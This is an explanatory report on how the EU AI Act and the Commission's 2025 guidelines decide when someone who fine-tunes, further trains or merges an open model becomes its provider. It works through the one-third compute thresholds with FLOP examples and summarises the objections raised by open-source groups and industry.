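# Open-source developers' objections to treating fine-tuners as model providers under the EU AI Act

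## How modifying a model can make someone its provider

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into such products, and places all its industry duties on the model's provider. A company that trains a large model from scratch and sells access to it is clearly a provider, but it is much less clear whether someone who trains a published model further and publishes the result is one too. In 2025 this became a dispute between open-source developers and the European Commission, the EU executive that enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

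Suppose a researcher in Warsaw downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). She trains it on another 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Polish text and uploads the result under her own name to a public repository, such as Hugging Face's. Has she become a provider, and if so, what must she do?

### The terms

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. It is uncertain when hobbyists and academics meet the commercial activity condition.

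Uploading a model can be enough to make someone its provider. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing a model on the market, and it treats the person who uploads the model, not the company that hosts it, as the provider. Models developed and used solely for scientific research fall outside the Act. But the Commission notes in its FAQ on the Act that an open-source release can count as placing on the market, so coming from a university does not by itself exempt the Warsaw upload.

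The researcher is a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes an existing general-purpose model. She started from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever its licence. She then did continued pretraining, which is further training on a large body of general data, often to add a language. Other modifiers use fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a small set of data for a particular use. Others use merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models into one with little or no new training.

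Both versions of the Commission's rule measure a modification by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into the training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large models of the standard transformer design, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* gives a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the compute, P the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The researcher's run therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^11) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, that took a hundred times as much compute, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

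Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. The AI Office tried both methods on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens and got 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close enough for a rule that works in powers of ten.

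### What a provider has to do

Articles 53 and 54 contain five basic duties. An exemption for open-source models lifts three of them.

| Duty | Article | Lifted by the open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request | 53(1)(a) | Yes |
| Give information to companies that want to build the model into their AI systems | 53(1)(b) | Yes |
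| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs | 53(1)(c) | No |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | 54 | Yes |

The Commission keeps the two copyright-related duties because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. For an open-source modifier, the practical burden of becoming a provider therefore mostly concerns training data.

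To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and its provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and enough information for others to use it. A model commonly called "open" may not qualify. Non-commercial and research-only clauses disqualify a model, as does a requirement to get a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The European Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

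Finally, the provider may not monetise the model. Charging commercial users counts as monetisation even if academics use the model free. So does offering the model only on the provider's own site and charging for access or showing paid advertising there. Requiring users' personal data for access also counts, unless the data are used only for the model's security. The July text allows optional paid support, whereas the AI Office's April draft treated technical support and other services as monetisation except between microenterprises.

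An open-source licence does not exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from any of the Act's duties. The Act reserves this category for the most capable general-purpose models and presumes that a model belongs to it once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In addition to the five duties, providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

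### From recital to threshold

The Act addresses when a modifier becomes a provider only in two recitals, which are paragraphs of the preamble that explain the articles. According to recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and a new model implies a new provider. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. If the Warsaw researcher were a provider, she would have to write a copyright policy and a public summary for her 100 billion Polish tokens, but not for the 10 trillion tokens that someone else chose.

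Neither recital contains a test for how much a model must change to count as a new one. The Commission borrowed a test from the Blue Guide, its general guidance on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. It then made two attempts to define "important" in terms of compute, which a developer could check.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
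|---|---|---|
| A model is general-purpose | above 10^22 FLOP, if it generates text or images | above 10^23 FLOP, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| A modifier becomes a provider | above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the original model | above a third of the original model's training compute |
| If the modifier can neither know nor estimate the original's compute | same limit | above a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22 |
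| A modifier becomes a provider of a model with systemic risk | above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original has systemic risk, or when original and modification together pass 10^25 | above a third of the original's compute when the original has systemic risk; if that is unknown, a third of 10^25 |
| The Warsaw run, 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP | presumed provider | not a provider |

The draft threshold, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, was a third of the compute at which the AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose. Because the threshold was fixed, modifiers of larger models would reach it with less training data. By the 6PD estimate, which counts six FLOP per parameter per training token, someone modifying an 8-billion-parameter model would reach it after about 62 billion tokens, compared with about 6 billion for an 80-billion-parameter model.

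The European Commission gives that reason in paragraph 66 of the guidelines for switching to a relative limit. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a share of the original compute treats models of different sizes alike. When the modifier trains the whole model, P appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so she crosses the one-third threshold only if she uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Warsaw researcher used one percent as many, and could train on about 3.3 trillion tokens before crossing it.

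The Commission also raised the compute threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model, from 10^22 FLOP in April to 10^23 in July. It explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower figure for research only, and that it no longer considered those models representative of what the Act should cover. The AI Office's own 1.1-billion-parameter example, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, was above the April threshold but is below the July one.

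The two changes reinforce each other. Any model that qualifies as general-purpose by its compute took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third of that compute is always more than 3.3 × 10^22, at least ten times the draft threshold. The fallback threshold equals this minimum, so a modifier who has to rely on it faces the strictest version of the rule. If the original developer had published no token count and the researcher could not estimate one, her limit would fall from about 3.3 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. She would still be well below it, but she would have lost most of her margin.

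In April the AI Office wrote that a modifier above the threshold "should be presumed" to be a provider. In July the Commission called the one-third threshold an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which it regards as the decisive question. Under that wording, a small modification that changes the model drastically could in principle make someone a provider, and a large one that changes little might not. The Commission's Q&A on the guidelines is more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one third. Developers can reasonably plan around the threshold, but it is not a guarantee, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority.

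It can also be unclear who the modifier is. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service and never holds the weights, either party might be the modifier. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Open-weight developers rarely face this doubt because they hold the weights themselves.

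The Commission gives two more reasons for holding heavy modifiers responsible. First, a modification that large has probably used a lot of new data, which the copyright policy and the public summary are meant to cover. Second, if the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a change, so someone else has to assess them. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

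In paragraph 67, the European Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more compute in future. This prediction is more plausible for the July threshold than for the April threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about which the AI Office had said much the same. The Warsaw run, an ordinary effort to add a language, would have exceeded the April threshold by more than 50%.

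### Timetable, and what changed in 2026

The AI Office consulted on the draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

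The thresholds for modifiers appear not to have changed during this period. In late April 2026 the European Commission's FAQ still gave the original one-third and fallback thresholds, and at the start of May the Commission's official page for the guidelines listed no revised version. The Act itself did change. In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

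The Commission's summary of its Omnibus proposal covers later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, lighter paperwork for smaller companies and more central supervision, but doesn't mention those who modify models. Philip Haynes's outline of the adopted changes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (November 2026), doesn't mention them either. These summaries suggest that the rules for modifiers stayed the same, but they don't prove it, because the final law included at least one change missing from the Commission's list, a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

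Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

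## What open-source groups and researchers objected to

Open-source groups began objecting to the EU's rules for AI models in 2023, two years before the AI Office proposed a threshold for modifiers. They wrote mostly about open models in general, asking whether volunteers could meet the duties and whether the duties were compatible with open licences. Much less of the published criticism concerns people who train someone else's model further, and some of it comes from a research institute and business associations.

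### Positions before the draft threshold

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of all "foundation models", its term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Article 28b of the Parliament's text would have required developers to assess risks with methods such as outside expert review, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. The text exempted open-source components from the Act, but not open-source foundation models.

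Six organisations opposed this in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper that the advocacy group Open Future published on 26 July 2023 with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION. The paper describes how developers fine-tune open models at a fraction of the original cost, for instance with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It presents this as an advantage of open models and does not ask for a separate rule for fine-tuners.

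In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of proposed amendments to the Parliament's text, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected that the same duties would apply to a powerful new base model and to a fine-tuned version of an existing one. It argued that an independent researcher who shares a fine-tuned model should not face the same requirements as a company releasing a base model for the first time. Stability AI wanted the Act to exclude free releases unless they were part of a commercial activity, and to reserve the heaviest duties for models intended for high-risk AI systems. It did not propose a threshold.

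After the Act became law in 2024, the argument moved to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how providers can comply. The law firm Akin pointed out in *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the first draft, released in November 2024, gave little guidance on when fine-tuning makes someone a provider. Hugging Face had answered an AI Office consultation on trustworthy general-purpose AI in September, and it commented on this draft too. In December it told its users in *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) that "modifications or fine-tuning of models also need to comply with obligations". The guide did not specify how large a modification had to be, and it did not object to the principle.

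Hugging Face's objections at this stage were about systemic risk. It set them out in two posts headed *EU AI Act*, published in December 2024 on the first draft and March 2025 on the third. In the March post, it argued that open developers could not show they had properly assessed risks such as "loss of control", because scientists had not agreed on how to measure them. It also doubted the official expectation that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, since small teams were reaching top performance partly by building on open models. It welcomed a measure that would spare developers repeated safety work on derived models. This was the closest it came in the post to discussing those who modify models, and it did not address when they become providers.

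The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected instead that early drafts of the Code required an acceptable-use policy and a ban on certain uses, while an open-source licence may not discriminate between fields of use. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the organisation says it raised the conflict in the first round of feedback, saw no improvement in the second draft and then wrote to the chairs with like-minded groups. The third draft made the policies optional and exempted open-source models from the ban. OpenForum Europe welcomed both changes in *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025). Cailean Osborne's guide for Linux Foundation Europe, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025), warns that the open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". None of these three texts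 discusses fine-tuners.

There is little public record of how open-source groups answered the April 2025 draft itself. Hugging Face lists a response from May 2025 to *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's announcement of the consultation. The list gives only a title, so it doesn't show what the company thought of the threshold. A short note by Open Future on the consultation covers only the conditions for the open-source exemption.

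### Duties written for large developers

The oldest objection is that meeting the duties takes a budget, legal staff and a formal organisation, which many open projects lack. If these projects must comply anyway, they may stop publishing and leave the field to companies that can afford compliance.

The joint paper called the quality management system the biggest obstacle, because it requires a finished product and staff who know both the law and the technology. Outside auditors would cost money, and it was unclear who in a loose collaboration would keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI, for example, had been a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue*, written for the final negotiations on the Act, also asked for small community projects to be protected from excessive compliance work.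 In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub warned that the Act might treat such projects like commercial products.

Stability AI applied the argument to fine-tuners. It added that a developer who customises an existing model may not have access to its training data, and so could not carry out the checks for bias and suitability that the Parliament's text required.

Much of this no longer applies. The final Act's basic duties do not include the quality management system, the database entry or the ten-year archive. Stability AI's problem of the missing original data also largely disappears, because a modifier is responsible only for the modification. The joint paper even accepted a baseline for every foundation model on the market that included technical documentation and risk assessment, which is more than the Act now requires of an ordinary open-source provider. However,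 it also proposed that publishing a model in an open repository should not count as placing it on the market, so the baseline would not have applied to most volunteers.

Open-source modifiers still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. In its March 2025 post, Hugging Face called the policy "a unique challenge" for organisations that release models for open-ended use in many jurisdictions, and complained that the third draft no longer made clear when small companies were exempt. Hugging Face had been more relaxed in its December 2024 guide, where it advised developers to respect robots.txt files, which state what automated programs may collect from a website, and described this and existing opt-out tools as a good start. The burden probably depends on the data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on documents she wrote herself has little to report, but adding a language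 with text collected from thousands of websites means dealing with every opt-out among them.

The reply is weaker for models with systemic risk, because the AI Office's April draft did not limit a modifier's duties for these models to the modification. It would have required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. A volunteer group could hardly manage that, although few such groups would have had enough computing power for the rule to apply to them.

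### Compute as a measure of change

Another objection is that training compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A developer can change a model's behaviour considerably with a short training run, or use a lot of compute and improve it only slightly.

On 22 May 2025, the last day of the consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit German institute that provides information services for science, answered "No" when asked whether compute was currently the best measure of how much a model had been modified. Its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) gave no separate reasons for this answer, but referred to the institute's arguments against using compute to decide which models are general-purpose.

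Those arguments vary in strength. FIZ Karlsruhe first argued that some capable models would fall below the proposed limit of 10^22 FLOP. Its example was OpenAI's o4-mini, which it said reportedly has about 8 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published that number, as FIZ Karlsruhe noted in a later answer about the company's models. Even if the number is right, a model of that size would reach the limit after training on about 200 billion tokens, and the AI Office's own example of a much smaller model used 3 trillion. The o4-mini example therefore gives little reason to think that capable models would fall below the limit.

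FIZ Karlsruhe also pointed out that a model performs better when its user puts relevant documents or worked examples into the prompt. But prompting does not change the parameters, so this has little bearing on how much a modifier has changed them. A more relevant argument was that developers would adapt their training methods to stay under any limit, which would force the Commission to keep revising it. The institute also asked whose compute should count when one model helps to train another.

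Its best evidence about modification comes from its answer to a different question, where it mentioned the "uncensored" and "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. People have weakened or removed these models' built-in restrictions, in some cases through additional training. Removing a model's refusals can greatly affect safety while taking very little compute compared with the original training.

FIZ Karlsruhe proposed three alternatives for deciding which models to regulate:

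- Providers would assess the risks of their model's likely uses, much as companies do under data protection law. The institute compared this with product safety rules, which are concerned with whether a plastic part has a sharp edge and not with how long the plastic was heated.
- Regulators would look at scores on several industry benchmarks. Developers already publish these, and have little reason to make their own models look weak.
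- If compute had to stay, models below a very low limit would always be exempt and models above a high one always covered. Between the two, regulators would weigh other criteria as well.

The AI Office had already conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy". It defended using compute as giving legal certainty, because many small developers would need a test they could check themselves, and it considered benchmarks too immature. FIZ Karlsruhe replied that benchmarks are evidently mature enough for companies to use in advertising, and that running them costs little compared with training a model. But a legal test has to stay the same long enough for people to plan around it, while a company can switch to a new benchmark when an old one becomes too easy.

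*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, favors direct tests of capability. It accepts compute as a measure for now but suggests letting developers choose a capability test instead. Developers who modify a model with systemic risk could show that the new model scores no higher than the original in most relevant benchmark categories.

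The risk assessment that FIZ Karlsruhe favoured would fit the Act's aims better than a compute limit, but it would be harder for small teams. A volunteer can estimate compute in a minute by multiplying parameters by tokens. A risk assessment would require volunteers to judge how other people might use a model and defend that judgement to a regulator, and the open-source groups had said volunteers could not do that kind of work.

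The AI Office asked for examples of modifications that passed the draft threshold but should not make the modifier a provider. FIZ Karlsruhe replied, "None that we know of", although it had rejected compute more firmly than most. The one-line answer may mean that nobody at the institute had looked for cases.

The AI Office also asked about modifications of models with systemic risk that stay below the compute threshold but change the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. FIZ Karlsruhe named fine-tuning for specific tasks or scenarios "like disinformation", which contradicts the AI Office's assumption that no modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The institute gave no model or measurement to support the example, and a provider might well foresee that someone would try this. Still, the answer is a problem for open-source developers who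 want to cite FIZ Karlsruhe against compute thresholds, because a test based on risk could impose duties on fine-tunes that use too little compute to reach a threshold.

### Compute that the modifier cannot know

A rule that refers to the original model's compute is hard to follow if the original developer keeps the figure secret. *Key concerns* states this problem most clearly. Under the third draft of the Code, providers would disclose their training compute to the AI Office and national authorities but not to the companies that build on their models. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, similarly complained in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that many providers do not disclose compute and that modifiers may have to rely on how the provider classifies its own model.

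Less information is missing for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the parameters can count them, so usually only the number of training tokens is unknown. FIZ Karlsruhe looked at a sample of models and found token counts harder to establish than parameter counts, including for the leading model on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard. It added that sometimes even the original provider may not know the total. In federated learning, for example, different organisations train copies of a model on their own devices and share only the updated parameters.

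Open-source developers had faced a similar problem in 2023, when the Parliament wanted them to report energy use. They often train on someone else's computers, and EleutherAI wrote that its cloud providers considered some of the required information proprietary.

The April draft mostly avoided the difficulty, because modifiers can measure the compute of their own training run. The original model's compute mattered only if the combined total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office applied that rule only to modifiers who knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it.

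*Key concerns* nevertheless recommends dropping the special case. A very small change to a model just under the limit could give a small company all the systemic-risk duties, and developers might skip minor safety improvements to avoid this. The objection to secret figures matters more under July's relative threshold, even though that threshold has a fallback.

FIZ Karlsruhe suggested that developers include the relevant figures in the metadata they publish with a model. It also argued that, if the Commission insisted on using compute, the open-source exemption should require developers to disclose it as part of the information on how to use a model. The developer already has the number, so publishing it would take little effort. Such a requirement would help people who modify open-source models, but not those who start from an open-weight model whose developer does not seek the exemption.

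### A fixed limit that ordinary work would cross

The final objection was to the level of the draft threshold. As models and datasets grow, a fixed limit covers more routine work like the Warsaw researcher's.

Business associations raised related objections. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for enterprise software companies, called the limit "arbitrary" in a press release by BSA (2025), and said that constant revisions would make it hard for smaller companies to plan. It asked for a risk-based approach in which a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly increasing a model's core capabilities and risks. AFME wanted fine-tuning treated as the ordinary activity of a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses AI in its work, unless it significantly widened the range of tasks or types of input and output. AFME agreed that compute was the best measure of modification, but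 objected to the consequences of crossing the limit. These groups wanted to protect narrow or internal tools, such as BSA's example of a model adjusted to filter emails. The April draft already left room for such tools, because a modifier would not become a provider if the modified model was no longer general-purpose, and the Act largely exempts models used only for internal processes. Neither exception applies to someone who publishes a broadly capable language model for anyone to download.

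The AI Office predicted that few modifications would meet the threshold for the time being, but gave no count to support this. FIZ Karlsruhe thought that nobody could reliably estimate how many models and developers the Act would cover, because fine-tuning is easy, strong models such as DeepSeek R1 are freely available, and a single Hugging Face entry can include many variants. This shows how little evidence there was for the AI Office's prediction, but does not refute it, since most such variants probably involve too little training to meet the threshold.

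The AI Office's better argument was that a modification of this size can be expected to change a model significantly. That fairly describes adding a language, which teams do to give a model an ability it lacked. The case for a higher limit therefore has to be that producing a copyright policy and a data summary burdens a small team more than it benefits everyone else, not that the modification is trivial. Neither FIZ Karlsruhe nor AFME estimated that burden.

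## Fine-tuning, continued pretraining and merging tested against the thresholds

The number of tokens a modifier can train on before crossing a threshold is the threshold divided by 6P, the compute for one training token. The table gives this number for five original models. The first three are round-number examples, and the last two are real models that the European Commission describes, without naming them, in an annex to the final guidelines.

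| Original model | Compute used to train it (FLOP) | Tokens to cross the draft threshold | Tokens to cross the fallback threshold | Tokens to cross the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 62.5 billion | 694 billion | 5 trillion |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.1 billion | 79 billion | 5 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^23 | 62.5 billion | 694 billion | 1 trillion |
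| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens (real) | 7.5 × 10^22 | 132 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens (real) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 833 billion | 9.3 trillion | 12 trillion |

The draft threshold was the same for every model, so people modifying the 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed it after using 0.05% as many tokens as the original developer, compared with 2.3% for the 600-million-parameter model.

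These are tokens processed, so a text counts again each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's annex trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

### Four typical projects

The AI Office and the Commission published compute figures for real original models but not for any real modification, so the projects below are illustrations. All start from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

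| Project | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original's compute | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of questions and answers | 4.8 × 10^18 | 0.0007% | none |
| Continued pretraining of the same model on 100 billion tokens of a new language | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% | draft |
| The same language data, with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% | draft and fallback |
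| Reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter model, which writes 500 billion tokens of answers and trains on the best 50 billion | 2.4 × 10^21, or 1.0 × 10^22 including the writing | 0.3% or 1.4% | none, or draft |

None of the projects comes near the one-third threshold. Small fine-tunes would not have made their developers providers under either version, since the first project would have to be more than 600 times larger to reach even the draft threshold. Under the one-third threshold, teams that add a language to a model do not become providers either, whatever the model's size.

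The fourth project's compute is harder to measure. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If developers discard nine out of ten answers, generating all ten therefore takes over three times as much compute as training on the one they keep.

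For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". That clearly covers the training, but whether it covers generating the answers, especially the discarded ones, is debatable. Counting that compute or leaving it out would have decided whether this developer was a provider under the draft. It makes no difference under the one-third threshold, though it could for a much longer run on a small model.

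Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, takes somewhat less compute than 6PD. The developer still runs the whole model but skips calculating changes to the original parameters, which accounts for about two of the six operations per parameter per token. The developer can therefore train on about 50% more tokens before crossing a given threshold. On the 70-billion-parameter model, that would have raised the draft limit from about 7 billion tokens to 11 billion.

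### What an undisclosed figure costs

The third project shows how the fallback can penalise a modifier when the original developer doesn't disclose its compute. If the team knows the original model's training compute, its own 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP is only 0.7% of that figure, far below the level that would make it a provider. If the team neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, its compute exceeds the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it should expect the Commission to treat it as a provider.

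For open-weight models this should happen rarely, because the fallback applies only when an estimate is impossible. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate within 30%, a much wider margin than the 5% for approximations in the April draft. An estimate does not always require a token count. For one language model with a billion parameters, the Commission took the 370,000 hours of chip time stated in the model's documentation, assumed the chips ran at half their peak speed, and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

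A rough lower bound would often resolve the question too. The team trained on 100 billion tokens, so it only has to show that the original developer used more than 300 billion. A model with 70 billion parameters would very likely exceed that, since the annex lists much smaller models trained on 10 trillion or more. The guidelines call for an estimate and don't specify whether a lower bound is enough, but it would be hard to argue that a team with such evidence cannot estimate the figure.

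The 30% margin matters more to a modifier close to the threshold. If a modifier estimates that the original model used 15 trillion tokens and could be wrong by 30%, the true threshold could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion.

### Originals with little training

The relative rule treats models of different sizes alike, but not models trained on different amounts of data. Suppose two teams each train an 8-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. The first team's model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens and the second's on 3 trillion. Both teams do the same work at the same cost, but the first adds 13% to the original compute and is not a provider, while the second adds 67% and is a provider.

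This result is defensible, because a model that has seen less text probably changes more when it sees 2 trillion new tokens, and the Commission wants to capture significant change. However, the Commission's stated reason for a relative rule concerns only the number of parameters. The rule leaves more room for further training to modifiers who start from the most heavily trained models, which mostly come from companies with a lot of computing power, than to those who build on modest academic models.

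The rule on modifiers becomes unclear when the original model was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model general-purpose. For example, if the original took 9 × 10^22 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^22, or 22%, the total is 1.1 × 10^23. The modifier has used less than a third of the original's compute, but the rule concerns changes to a general-purpose model, and by compute the original was not one.

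On one reading, the modifier has developed a new general-purpose model and is its provider, like anyone who trains one from scratch. On another, only her own 2 × 10^22 FLOP counts, which is far below the 10^23 threshold. The European Commission explicitly adds the compute behind reused parameters only when it explains cumulative compute, the measure for systemic risk, and that favours the second reading. But the second reading would let someone add 9 × 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10^22, nearly tripling its training compute, while her own contribution stayed below the threshold. The Commission would probably look at what such a model can do, since it allows for exceptions both above and below the threshold.

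This can happen with a modification below a third of the original's compute only if the original used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. With a smaller original, any modification that lifts the total past 10^23 is also larger than a third. The real 3.8-billion-parameter model in the first table is almost exactly at the lower edge of this range. If the Commission considered it general-purpose because of its abilities, it would also be an exception to the pattern that a modifier is better off knowing the original's compute. The one-third threshold would be 1.1 trillion tokens, lower than the fallback's 1.5 trillion.

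### Merging

The simplest way to merge models is to average their parameters, which involves no training. Not counting the compute used to train the original models, averaging three models with 70 billion parameters each takes roughly 2 × 10^11 operations, less than a ten-billionth of the draft threshold.

The April draft also contained a rule that could give a merged model a very large compute total. In section 3.4.2, the AI Office wrote that when someone creates a model by combining smaller ones or reusing existing parameters, the compute used to train the source models counts toward the new model's cumulative total.

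A hobbyist might merge three fine-tunes of the same 70-billion-parameter model, each trained on a further 100 billion tokens. Each fine-tune took 6.34 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the original model's training. Adding the three totals gives 1.9 × 10^25, almost twice the limit for systemic risk, but this counts the original training three times. Counting it once gives 6.4 × 10^24, well below the limit. Counting it twice would put even a merge of two fine-tunes over the limit.

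The AI Office did not say how to count compute when merged models share a common ancestor. Its wording allows the sensible reading that the shared training run counts once, because the compute "used to train the original models" includes that run only once, but a cautious developer could not be sure this reading was correct.

The final guidelines keep the rule. In annex A.1, the European Commission names merging and averaging and includes the compute used to train the combined parameters in the cumulative total. It still doesn't mention shared ancestry. The definition of training compute for models without systemic risk has changed, and now covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Someone who merges such models therefore has a good argument that she has used almost no training compute and is not a provider.

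She can be less certain if the originals have systemic risk, because for those models the Commission defines training compute as the cumulative total. If the total for the modification includes the training of the other models in the merge, combining two equally large models exceeds the one-third threshold without any new training. The guidelines refer throughout to "the original model" in the singular and give no worked example of a merge. Requiring a full set of risk assessments for a few seconds of arithmetic would be strange, although a merge of very capable models could in principle have abilities that neither original provider tested.

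Towards the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This favours developers who publish their datasets, as many open-source projects do.

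### The draft's sum rule

Under the April draft, a small modification could also bring the systemic-risk duties if it lifted the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP.

Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who trains it on another 300 billion tokens adds 2%, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^25. She would have had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the entire model. If the original model had used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, she would have faced these duties only after adding about 3 × 10^24, fifteen times as much as in the first case.

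The AI Office's reason for the rule is sensible. Nobody has to assess the systemic risks of an original model below the limit, so if a modification pushes it above the limit, the new model could reach the public without any assessment unless the modifier does one. The rule's weakness is that the original developer supplied nearly all the compute and probably created nearly all the risk.

Microsoft was the source of *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the unsigned paper in the German lobby register that objects to this rule. The register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) names Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the filer. The company sent the paper to the German economics ministry in June 2025, after the AI Office's consultation had closed.

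Microsoft warned that the rule would discourage small safety improvements and objected that it applied only to companies modifying someone else's model. For a developer modifying its own model, the draft's only test was whether the modification exceeded a third of the relevant limit. Microsoft also pointed out that the rule required detailed estimates although there was no standard method for measuring compute. The example supports this, since even the 5% error the draft allowed would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the original model, more than twice the compute used for the entire modification.

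Microsoft is a large provider with its own interest in narrowing the systemic-risk category, and in the same paper it asked the Commission to raise the limit from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Its argument about the sum rule still holds, and it applies more strongly to a volunteer group than to Microsoft.

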